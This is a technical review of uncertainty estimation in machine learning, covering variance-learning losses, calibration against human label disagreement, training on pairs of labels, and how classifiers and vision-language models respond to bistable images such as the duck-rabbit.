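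The network first found roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the residuals. It then began to fit the curve from one end, and the variance there shrank. Once the variance matches the squared residual, a point pulls on the predicted mean with a strength of about 1 divided by its residual. A point with an error of 0.01 then pulls with a strength of 100, and a point with an error of 0.3 with a strength of about 3. Under squared error, the second point would pull 30 times harder than the first. In effect, training sampled points in the badly fitted region about 100 times less often than uniform sampling would.

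The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, *β-NLL*, multiplies each point's loss by its predicted variance raised to the power β. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The derivative for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / v^(1−β).

With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the mean trains exactly as it does under squared error. With β = 0.5, the starting point they recommend, the ratio of 10,000 between the two points falls to 100. The best variance is still the expected squared residual for every β, but the weighted loss no longer measures forecast quality, so they advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL.

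One test was to predict how an object slides when an agent acts on it. The typical error was 0.0192 with the ordinary NLL, 0.0064 with β = 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared error. The model trained with the ordinary NLL fitted the easy cases very accurately and assigned high variance to the rest, including the physical interactions that mattered most.

The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On 12 standard data sets, squared error gave the most accurate means, or statistically tied for the most accurate, on all of them. β = 0.5 did so on seven and the ordinary NLL on five. When the whole predicted distribution was scored, a loss based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, was best or tied on ten data sets, and β = 0.5 on five.

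Seitzer and colleagues don't claim that one β suits every problem. Ignoring points with large errors is sensible if those points are noisy, and Kendall and Gal had presented this as an advantage of the loss in 2017. It is a mistake if the points are merely difficult, and you can't tell from the residuals alone which is the case.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, remove the conflict. They train the mean with squared error and prevent the variance output from changing any features it shares with the mean. The mean is then provably as accurate as if the network had no variance output. But the shared features may not contain the information needed to predict the variance. For example, if the mean of a measurement depends on temperature and its noise on humidity, a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information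 about humidity.

### Variances that shrink to zero

The predicted variance can also be too small, because the network fits part of the noise. Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* (1996), explain this with the simplest case, estimating one mean and one variance from N readings. The readings lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so their average squared distance from their own mean has an expected value of only (N − 1)/N times the true variance, or two-thirds for three readings. The bias is worse for a flexible curve with many parameters.

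A large network can fit every training point exactly. All the residuals are then zero, and the loss for each point is ½ ln v, which falls without limit as the variance v approaches zero. Training therefore keeps shrinking v, even if the data are very noisy.

Underestimating the noise raises the average loss on new cases. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the network has learned to predict 0.01. For a new reading 0.5 away from the predicted mean, the NLL is about 1,246 nats, whereas predicting the correct standard deviation would have given about 0.7.

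Bishop and Qazaz measured the effect with 100 simulated data sets of ten points each. Fitting the mean and variance together gave an average NLL of 17.1 on the other data sets, even after they left out the most extreme failures. A Bayesian version, which averages over all plausible curves when it estimates the noise, averaged 1.38.

A simpler safeguard is to learn the variance from data that was not used to fit the mean, as Nix and Weigend already did. They trained the mean on one half of the data with squared error, then froze it and trained the variance on the other half. Finally, they trained both together on a new split. This order also helps with the weighting problem, because the mean is already reasonable when the variances begin to affect it.

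### Fitting the variance afterwards

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) revisits this idea with modern networks. The method leaves out the final joint training, so it can add a variance estimate to a network already trained to predict only the mean.

Their method freezes the network and uses held-out data that played no part in training it. For each layer, it fits a variance to this data by taking a weighted sum of the layer's features and passing it through a function that makes it positive. Each layer's variance gives a bell curve with the same centre but a different width, and the predictive distribution is the average of these curves. Using several layers helps because the last one often doesn't contain the information about noise in a form that a weighted sum can use.

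The main test used QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed chemical properties. The investigators trained on 110,000 molecules, held out 10,000 and tested on 10,381. They compared their method with networks that learned the mean and variance together, both before and after multiplying all the variances by one constant chosen on the held-out data. These are the NLLs for four of the ten properties, with the ordinary NLL as the joint training loss:

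| Property | One width for all inputs | Joint training | Joint training, rescaled | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.85 | 28.5 | −2.93 | −3.46 |
| Energy of the highest occupied orbital | −1.69 | 281 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | −4.15 | −4.49 | −4.81 | −4.97 |
| Polarizability | −0.41 | 127 | −1.36 | −1.04 |

Without rescaling, joint training gave very poor results for three of the four properties. Multiplying the variances by a single constant fixed most of the problem, so they must often have been ranked roughly correctly but far too small. Jordahn and colleagues conclude that many of the older methods do well if training continues until the mean stops improving and the variances are then rescaled using held-out data.

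The first row qualifies that conclusion, because after rescaling, joint training was barely better than using one width for all molecules. It had therefore learned little about which molecules' energies were harder to predict. For this energy and three related ones, only the variances fitted afterwards were well calibrated and also varied between molecules. The gain of 0.53 nats means they gave typical outcomes about 1.7 times the density.

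Polarizability is an exception. The mean-only network had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.044 for joint training, and fitting a variance afterwards cannot improve the mean. β-NLL also did better on a data set of California house prices (0.43 compared with 0.52).

Adding a variance after training is most attractive for networks that take too much compute to retrain. UMA, a chemistry model, was trained on 100 million molecules from one data set alone. With 10,000 held-out molecules, the method reduced UMA's NLL to −1.36, compared with 0.29 when a single width was used for all predictions.

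Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the training failure that Seitzer and colleagues described. They suggest that other researchers may have stopped training when the NLL on held-out data was lowest, before the mean had finished learning. This is plausible for some published comparisons, but early stopping cannot explain the failure on the sine curve, where the mean was still wrong after 10 million updates. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do better even on that curve, so the failure may be less common in the large networks that people now use.

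### How much of the learned variance is noise

Many papers call the learned variance aleatoric uncertainty. But the loss only makes it match the expected squared residual, which by the same algebra as for squared error is

E[(y − μ(x))² | x] = Var(y|x) + (μ(x) − m(x))²,

where m(x) is the true mean. The last term is the model's own misfit. If a network predicted a flat line through the sine curve, its best constant variance would be about 0.08, when the variance of the noise is 0.0001. Nearly all the "noise" would be a curve that the network had failed to learn.

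Nix and Weigend's second example was a recording of a laser's intensity, in which the only known noise was rounding to the nearest whole number. The predicted standard deviations nevertheless ranged from 0.5, the minimum they allowed, to 6.9. They used these values to show where the model was inaccurate. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) assumes that its data contain no noise, so what it calls aleatoric uncertainty comes mainly from the limits of the model. The uncertainty in the QM9 results probably also comes mainly from the model's limits, because the properties were calculated, not measured.

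Including the misfit in the variance helps someone who only wants to predict the next value, since the error will occur whatever its cause. The cause matters when someone uses the variance to decide whether to buy a better sensor or improve the model. Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, found that flow models that had not fully learned a function also spread their predictions too widely, and that this extra spread could not be told apart from real noise using the predictions alone. The extra spread shrank with more training or data, whereas real noise would not.

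Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how well 17 methods estimate noise. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets and simulated the outputs with noise levels they had set. The rank correlation between the estimated and true noise ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 across methods, so the better methods were good at identifying which inputs were noisier. Rank correlation does not measure whether the estimated noise levels were the right size.

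The choice of loss also matters, because a model can output a variance without learning anything about the noise. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the code of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot, whose developers wrote that its variance "captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively". The code drew a random value from a bell curve with the predicted mean μ and variance v, and used the squared difference between that value and the observation y as the loss. On average this equals (μ − y)² + v, which is smallest when v is zero. Singh derived this result and showed it in a test with simulated noise of known size. The NLL, by contrast, is smallest when v equals the expected squared residual.

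The learned variance can also be too small far from the training data, where the loss includes no residuals and the variance is only an extrapolation. Kendall and Gal addressed this in 2017 by running the network many times with different units randomly switched off and combining the predicted distributions. The combined distribution is wider where the predicted means differ more. Stirn and colleagues cite evidence that this approach can also underestimate the true variance.

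Even with a perfectly fitted mean, a single bell curve can't distinguish two peaks from one wide one. The best curve for an output near either +1 or −1 could also describe a single answer with very noisy readings. A mixture density network could show the difference. So could the residuals, given enough such cases. Only about 52% of them would be smaller than one predicted standard deviation, instead of the 68% expected for a bell curve, and practically all would be smaller than two. A coverage check that pools these cases with many others might miss the pattern.

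The most direct test is to measure the same input repeatedly and compare the results with the prediction. If the predicted variance is well above the variance of the measurements, it must include the model's misfit as well as noise. A histogram of the measurements would also show whether their distribution has a second peak. For a photograph or a drawing, the equivalent is to ask many people to label it.

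## Inputs labelled by many people

If 100 people label the same photograph and 70 of them call it a cat, an investigator can compare that 70% with the probability of "cat" that a model gave for that photograph. With patients, who each have only one outcome, the investigator has to pool cases with similar predictions, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Comparing each photograph separately prevents this.

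### Comparing a prediction with the label shares

The shares of people who give each label to an input form its *label distribution*. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, treat every label as an independent draw from an underlying distribution for that input, which the observed shares estimate. Write sₖ for the observed share of label k and fₖ for its predicted probability. Researchers mainly use three measures:

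- cross-entropy, −Σ sₖ ln fₖ
- total variation, ½ Σ |fₖ − sₖ|
- entropy difference, H(f) − H(s), where the entropy H(p) is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the shares of three labels are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. The total variation distance is 0.20, which is also the model's largest error in the probability of any label or group of labels. The prediction's entropy is 0.61 nats and the labels' is 0.90, and the difference of −0.29 means the model is overconfident. A prediction of 10%, 30% and 60% would have an entropy difference of zero even though it reverses the order of the labels. The cross-entropy of the first prediction is 1.00. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the labels, 0.90, and the excess of 0.10 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

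Even the true probabilities would not match the observed shares exactly, because of sampling error. The table shows how large this error is. The last two columns are calculated for three equally likely labels.

| Labels per input | Standard error of a 50% share | Average total variation of the true probabilities | Average shortfall in the entropy of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 0.18 | 0.11 nats |
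| 50 | 7 points | 0.08 | 0.02 nats |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.06 | 0.01 nats |

Ten labels are too few to judge one prediction closely. Scarce labels affect cross-entropy least, because it is an average over labels and is strictly proper even with one label per input. Total variation is not strictly proper with one label, because it then reduces to the absolute error. Baan and colleagues call total variation a proper score, which is true only if the label shares are close to exact.

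### Photographs with fifty labels each

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They paid 2,571 people to sort 200 images each, and excluded 14 who got more than a quarter of the deliberately easy images wrong. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. The photographs' low resolution was useful because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects.

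The researchers took networks already trained on 50,000 other images with one official label each. They then trained them further on 9,000 of the relabelled images and tested them on the remaining 1,000, rotating the images so that each served once as a test. These are the cross-entropies with the human labels, in nats, for three of the eight networks:

| Network | No further training | Official labels | Average shares for each class | Each image's own shares |
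|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| ResNet (preactivation) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The best possible score is the average entropy of the labels. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives this as 0.17, so training on the human labels reduced VGG's excess over the best possible score from 0.54 to 0.17. Giving every cat image the same average label already helped a lot, so much of the gain did not require knowing which images had divided people. More accurate networks did not always fit the human labels better. Before further training, the most accurate of the eight networks was not among the three that fitted the labels best.

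### Sentence pairs and majority labels

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each item. In most of the data, people read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. Two of the three parts come from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI. They contain only pairs whose most popular label had received just three of five votes, so they can't be used to estimate how often people disagree about ordinary pairs.

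*SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on aligning language models with ambiguous labels, describes how people wrote the SNLI pairs. Given a photo caption, they had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each pair thus had an intended answer, but later readers often disagreed. For one ChaosNLI item, 100 people judged whether a woman who crafts a design on a loom is sewing, and 35 answered "true", 31 "neither" and 34 "false".

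Such pairs are a problem for the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which here is the average gap between a model's highest probability and how often its top label is right. Researchers usually count the majority label as right. Baan and colleagues consider an oracle that predicts the label shares exactly. When people split 60 to 40, it gives the majority label a probability of 0.6. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% and its calibration error on such pairs is 0.4. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have to give the majority label a probability of 1 even when nearly half of the people rejected that label.

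The majority vote causes this problem, not the disagreement. If an investigator instead drew one person's label at random for each pair, the oracle's top label would match the drawn label about 60% of the time when the oracle gave its top label a probability of 0.6. With enough pairs, the oracle's ECE would approach zero.

Baan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation from the human labels fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The typical entropy difference went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident. For comparison, they predicted each pair's shares from 20 of its 100 votes. Based on sampling theory, the average total variation of such a prediction is about 0.11 or less, so RoBERTa was clearly worse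 than a small group of people. RoBERTa is several generations old, so these results do not show how well current language models match human disagreement.

### A calibration error for label shares

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, changes one term of the ECE for yes-or-no questions. As usual, the investigator sorts cases into bins by predicted probability. The formula then compares the average prediction p̄ in each bin b with the average label share s̄, instead of with the frequency of "yes" among hard labels:

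SMECE = Σ (n_b/n) |p̄_b − s̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in the bin and n the total. In a simulation of 5,000 cases with known probabilities, the true probabilities had a SMECE of exactly 0 and an overconfident model had about 0.08. Ordinary ECE, with every probability above one half rounded up to "yes", ranked the overconfident model first, at 0.04 against 0.12. More data did not help. With 10,000 cases, the ECE of the true probabilities was still 0.115.

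Leznik also argues, mistakenly, that ECE favours overconfident models when the labels are random draws, because a prediction of 0.51 is always about 0.5 away from an outcome of 0 or 1. ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the predictions, and Leznik acknowledges in the introduction that ECE tends to zero for the true probabilities in this case.

SMECE needs fewer labels per input than total variation, because sampling errors average out within each bin. But the model's errors can cancel too. A model that predicts 0.5 for two photographs with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has a SMECE of 0, while its total variation is 0.4 on both. Total variation is probably the better choice when there are enough labels to check each input.

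### Disagreement as error

Matching people's labels is not useful when the labels are wrong. Most CIFAR-10 photographs show one recognisable kind of object, so someone who labels a cat as a dog has made a mistake. Baan and colleagues say that an important challenge is to separate real disagreement from noise, such as careless answers by people who only want to be paid. They add that annotators may fall into subgroups with different opinions, in which case the overall share of each label represents none of the subgroups.

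Most of the disagreement between labellers in CIFAR-10H seems to come from the images rather than from random clicks. Random clicks would be spread evenly over the images, whereas Peterson and colleagues found most of the disagreement in about 30% of them. But random clicks could still matter a great deal. If people clicked at random on 2% of the trials, the label shares would have an average entropy of about 0.09 nats even if nobody was ever in doubt, which is about half of the observed 0.17.

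The instructions can also influence the shares. For part of ChaosNLI, the instructions warned people that a program would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them. The warning discourages careless answers, but it may have led some people to choose the label they expected others to choose.

Careful experts can disagree even when the image contains the answer. Kohl (2020), in *Semantic Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, studied prostate lesions on MRI scans. Radiologists grade these lesions by eye, and their grades vary widely. Simple machine learning models, and even some single measurements taken from the scans, did better than an individual expert. A model that reproduced the spread of the experts' grades would have done worse than one that used the scan well.

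Whether a model should match the distribution of people's labels depends on its purpose. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could use predictions of that distribution to infer what nearby human drivers will do. The car would then need to predict people's mistakes too. But a doctor who wants to know whether a lesion is malignant needs the biopsy result, not a forecast of colleagues' opinions.

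Human labels may still help a model that has to identify the object. Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the relabelled images, using either the official labels or the human shares. The human shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar images, such as zebras in the class "horse". The benefit may have come more from learning which classes look alike than from the shares for individual images. On one set of new photographs, VGG's cross-entropy was 0.62 after further training on official labels, 0.51 with the average shares for each class and 0.49 with each image's own shares.

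### Two ways to outline a lesion

Disagreement is harder to represent when the output has many parts. In *segmentation*, a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as lesion or healthy tissue. Suppose two doctors agree on the core of a lesion, but only one includes a neighbouring patch of 60 pixels. If the two readings are equally likely, every pixel in the patch has a 0.5 probability of being labelled lesion.

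A model can predict all of these pixel probabilities correctly and still fail to represent either reading. On a map of probabilities, the patch is a uniform grey. If the model samples each pixel separately, the patch comes out speckled, and the chance of matching either doctor's outline is 2 × 0.5⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The cross-entropy for the patch is 60 ln 2, or about 42 nats. With a model of the *joint* distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole outlines, it would be only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

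Kohl developed two networks that predict such joint distributions. The first draws a short list of random numbers, z, from a distribution that depends on the image x, and then uses both to label all the pixels:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(z | x) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z) dz.

Given z, the network treats the pixels as independent, but they all depend on the same z, so each sample can be a coherent outline. In the example, z could be a single number, with positive values adding the whole patch and negative values leaving it out. The formula is a mixture, like a mixture density network's, but with a continuous range of components. The second network uses random numbers at several spatial scales, so different parts of the image can vary independently. If a scan has two lesions with two plausible outlines each, this network can produce all four combinations. Kohl reports that the first network outperformed the alternatives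 tested and had well-calibrated uncertainties.

### What two labels reveal

The joint distribution of two labels for the same input also contains information that the separate probabilities lack. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. Every X-ray with this prediction might be ambiguous, with doctors split evenly on each, or half might show breaks that clearly need a cast and half breaks that clearly don't, with the model unable to tell them apart. One label per X-ray can't distinguish these two cases.

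A second, independent label distinguishes the two cases. The two doctors disagree half of the time if the X-rays are ambiguous, but always agree if the X-rays are clear and the model just can't tell them apart. Given the model's prediction, the two labels are independent in the first case and perfectly correlated in the second.

The general rule takes two lines. Let Q be the true probability of "cast" for a given X-ray. Two doctors chosen at random both answer "cast" with probability Q², so among all X-rays with the same prediction this happens with probability E[Q²]. If the labels were independent within that group, the probability would be (E[Q])². The difference is

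E[Q²] − (E[Q])² = Var(Q),

which is the group's grouping loss, the error from giving one probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ. With true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in equal numbers, both doctors say "cast" 41% of the time instead of 25%, and the grouping loss is 0.16. Ordinary data gave only a lower bound on this quantity, whereas pairs of labels make it possible to estimate it directly.

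### Training a model on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to predict both labels at once. For ten classes, the output head gives a 10 × 10 table of probabilities, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. They then compute how much the model's probability for a label y rises once it has seen that another person chose y:

V(y) = p(y) [p(second is y | first is y) − p(y)].

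They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which doesn't help if the student already knows how the experts' answers are distributed. The probability stays at 0.5 for the ambiguous X-rays, so V is 0. For the unambiguous ones it rises to 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the expected squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one. So among predictions with V = 0.0005, for example, the true probability is within 0.1 of the predicted one in at least 95% of cases.

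The usual alternative is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, whose disagreement serves as the measure of ignorance. Johnson and colleagues compared the two methods on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10H that they had not used in training. They also built a harder version, with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image. The table gives the average squared error of the probabilities, summed over classes, as each method estimated it and as measured against the human labels:

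| Data | Ensemble of eight: estimated | Ensemble of eight: measured | Best pair model: estimated | Best pair model: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Harder version | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder images, but its estimate of that error did not change. Networks of the same design trained on the same data can all miss the same pattern and agree on a wrong answer. The ensemble predicted about as well as the pair model, so only its estimate of its own error was poor. Pair training also underestimated the error when used with a more ordinary network, giving 0.052 when the error was 0.068.

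The method also works when a question has many correct answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π, such as whether a digit is even or how its name is spelled. A statement may have a low probability because many other statements are also true or because the model is uncertain about the digit. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 7 and 4, and would give "It is 7" a probability of 0.1 if it were certain that the digit was 7. It then gives this statement a probability of 0.05, which rises to 0.1 after it has seen the same statement from someone else. Dividing 0.05 by 0.1 gives 0.5, the probability that the statement is true. Filtering by this ratio let the model answer more questions with fewer false statements than the other filters tested, though the model was sometimes miscalibrated and produced ratios above 1.

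The two labels have to come from different people. If a single label is duplicated, the two copies always agree, so all uncertainty would look like ignorance. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* proves for numerical outputs that a model trained on pairs made from one observation per input can estimate only the total uncertainty. Random mistakes by annotators are independent, so the method counts them as ambiguity.

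### Higher-order calibration

With two labels per input, an investigator can estimate the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore consider models that predict a mixture of label distributions. For the ambiguous X-rays, the right mixture is 50% for every scan, and for the others it is 100% for half of the scans and 0% for the rest. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs with the same predicted mixture, the true label distributions occur in the predicted proportions. Its estimate of ambiguity is then correct on average over those inputs. With k labels per input, an investigator can check an approximate version of higher-order calibration, whose error shrinks like 1/√k.

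*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker condition for yes-or-no outcomes, which requires only that the average of each predicted mixture match the frequency of the event. Checking this condition would expose a model whose confident and unconfident predictions of 50% are wrong in opposite directions. The check needs only one label per input, but it doesn't test whether the spread of the mixture is right.

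To build a higher-order calibrated model, Ahdritz and colleagues took an ordinary image classifier and sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. In each group, they recorded the sets of labels that people had given to half of the images, and used these as the predicted mixture for the other half. They measured ambiguity as the entropy of an image's label distribution. The average error in estimated ambiguity was 0.307 with two labels per image, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, no better than the calibrated model with two labels per image. The ranking is more useful than the numbers, which are hard to reconcile with an average entropy of 0.17, because estimating zero for every image should give an average error no larger than that.

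Part of the improvement with more labels comes from using entropy to measure ambiguity. Two labels either agree, which gives an entropy of 0, or differ, which gives 0.69. For an image on which people divide 90 to 10, two labels differ 18% of the time, so the average entropy from two labels is 0.12, while the true entropy is 0.33. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels are enough for another measure of ambiguity, 4Q(1 − Q), which is twice the probability that two people disagree. That measure seems the better choice when labels are scarce.

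Ahdritz and colleagues note that their method does not work for health outcomes, which occur only once per patient.

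## Ambiguous figures shown to people and models

Psychologists call the duck-rabbit a *bistable image* because it has two stable readings, and viewers usually see only one at a time. It is a natural test of whether a model can predict two answers for one input, although deciding which probabilities would be right is harder than it seems.

### What people see

People who keep looking at a bistable image see it switch between two readings. The Necker cube, for example, is a wireframe drawing that can be seen as a cube from above or from below. In *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity*, observers watched one for five minutes at a time, pressing one key for each reading and a third for mixed or patchy views. A reading lasted 6.6 seconds on average, but this varied widely between observers. *How intermittent presentation affects conscious perceptual reversals of ambiguous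 figures* found that readings switched more often when the figure flashed on and off.

*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reviews what else changes people's reports. Turning the duck-rabbit slightly can change the answer, as can looking at the rabbit's mouth instead of the duck's beak. People also see a rabbit more readily at Easter. When two identical copies are side by side, many people can't at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, but the phrase "duck eats rabbit" helps them do so.

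### Three targets for one drawing

A calibrated model's probabilities for a bistable image could match any of several frequencies. Suppose 80 of 100 viewers of the duck-rabbit drawing name the duck first. As they keep looking, they see the duck for an average of 4 seconds at a time and the rabbit for 6, so they see the duck 40% of the time. Nearly everyone agrees, when asked, that the drawing can be seen as a duck and that it can be seen as a rabbit.

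| Question | Duck | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal will a new viewer name first? | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Which animal does a viewer see at a random moment? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Can the drawing be seen as this animal? | about 1 | about 1 |

A model that gives the duck a probability of 0.8 has the best possible expected Brier score for the first question, 0.16. For the second question, the same forecast has an expected score of 0.40, while a forecast of 0.4 would score 0.24. A softmax over "duck" and "rabbit" can't represent the answer to the third question, because its outputs add up to 1. The model would need a separate yes-or-no probability for each animal, or an extra class for "both".

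The first two targets can move in opposite directions. In *Opposite Influence of Perceptual Memory on Initial and Prolonged Perception*, people watched a globe that seemed to turn either left or right. The investigators first showed it briefly, with blank periods in between, which made viewers see the same direction each time. When the viewers then watched without a break, spells of the other direction lasted much longer than usual, while spells of the familiar direction lasted about as long as before, so viewing time shifted towards the other direction.

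The right target depends on the use. Predicting what the next museum visitor will call the drawing requires data on what people report first. A caption for someone who can't see the drawing should probably mention both animals. Any target based on reports also reflects how people decide what to report, which *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* describes as a possible source of bias.

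### Generated images between duck and rabbit

Testing a model against people's choices requires many answers to the same images. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) collected them for 300 images made with Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into lists of numbers, called an *embedding*, and draws a picture to match. They mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in the proportions 1 − α and α, with α between 0.3 and 0.7. They also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture follows the embedding. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit".

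For each person and guidance scale, the investigators fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers:

P(rabbit | α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − m))).

The midpoint m is the mixture at which the person answers "rabbit" half the time. If m is below 0.5, the person leans towards rabbit, because a picture that is less than half rabbit is enough to reach that rate. The number λ allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong key on a clear picture, by letting the curve level off at, say, 2% and 98%. The slope at the midpoint is (1 − 2λ)β/4. With a slope of 6, raising α by 0.01 near the midpoint adds about six percentage points to the share of "rabbit" answers.

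Hu and colleagues ran the same images through eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They averaged each classifier's softmax probabilities over two duck classes and over three rabbit classes, then rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. If the rescaled rabbit average for an image was 0.7, a simulated participant answered "rabbit" with probability 0.7. They simulated nineteen participants for each classifier and fitted curves to the answers as they had for the people. The table gives the average midpoints and slopes for people and three of the classifiers.

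| Observer | Midpoint, guidance 7.5 | Midpoint, guidance 15 | Slope, guidance 7.5 | Slope, guidance 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 0.485 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 0.436 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | 0.445 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 0.464 | 7.2 | 3.9 |

All eight classifiers leaned further towards rabbit than people did, at every guidance scale. Seven also switched more sharply, but the slope for AlexNet, the oldest, was well below people's at the two highest guidance scales. The slopes are less certain than the midpoints because most of the 95% intervals given for the slopes do not contain the estimates.

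Together, the two differences produce large gaps. At guidance 7.5 and α = 0.5, a curve with people's average midpoint and slope gives "rabbit" about 62% of the time (taking λ as zero), while the corresponding curve for ResNet-50 gives about 93%. As a forecast of what the next person will choose, 93% is badly overconfident. It isn't necessarily wrong about the picture, because α = 0.5 is only the midpoint between two embeddings and there is no reason the image there should look half like a rabbit.

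Some of the lean towards rabbit may come from the list of classes. ImageNet's two duck classes are the drake and the red-breasted merganser, so a duck that resembles neither may lose probability to other birds. Averaging the probabilities within each animal makes the lean smaller than adding them would. Adding is normal for mutually exclusive classes, but here it would multiply the odds of rabbit by 1.5. Rescaling also discards the probability the classifier assigned to the other 995 classes. Averages of 0.003 for rabbit and 0.001 for duck become 0.75 and 0.25, although the classifier gave both animals almost no probability.

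The curves pool ten images for each mixture and guidance scale, and nineteen answers per image are too few to check any single image closely. The images also differ from the classic drawing. Hu and colleagues distinguish bistable images from indeterminate ones, which don't support any coherent reading, and blending two embeddings could produce either kind. Viewers had to choose "duck" or "rabbit" even if they saw a strange hybrid, so their answers can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

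### One animal per answer

Image classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of labels, but a *vision-language model*, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, could answer that the drawing shows both animals. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested twelve early models on 29 bistable images, mostly by comparing the probabilities of two labels. Most models clearly preferred one reading. Changing the brightness or tint had little effect, while rotating the image or rewording the question had more.

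Those preferences came partly from the words. When the investigators changed the brightness or tint until the picture was a single colour, most models still had similar preferences. Replacing a label with a less common synonym could also shift the result. A model's probability for the label "duck" therefore depends on how readily it produces the word as well as on the picture. The preferences matched people's first reports poorly, but only three people answered, too few for a firm comparison. A better comparison used eight versions of Rubin's vase, which can also look like two faces. In an earlier experiment, 70 people had favoured the vase in some versions and the faces in others, but the models didn't follow that pattern.

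Takatsuki and colleagues studied fewer images in more depth. Their main experiments used five models from the LLaVA family, small open models that share the same kind of image encoder. They asked each model to list every animal in the picture, started its answer with "I see a", and recorded the probabilities of the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. For a classic version of the duck-rabbit, duck-related tokens were more probable in all five models, but rotating the image slightly made rabbit-related tokens more probable.

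Because the models might have memorised the famous drawing, the investigators also generated 50 new images that look like a duck in one orientation and a rabbit after a quarter turn. The preferred animal clearly switched at some angle in 40 to 44 of these images, depending on the LLaVA model. A red circle near the rabbit's mouth or the duck's beak shifted the probabilities towards that animal, similar to how where people look is related to which animal they report seeing. This pattern was less consistent in four models from other families.

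Hints such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" also shifted the probabilities, but only when the picture could be seen as the suggested animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter hints raised that animal's probability to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous images, but left it at 0.05 or below on pictures that showed only the other animal.

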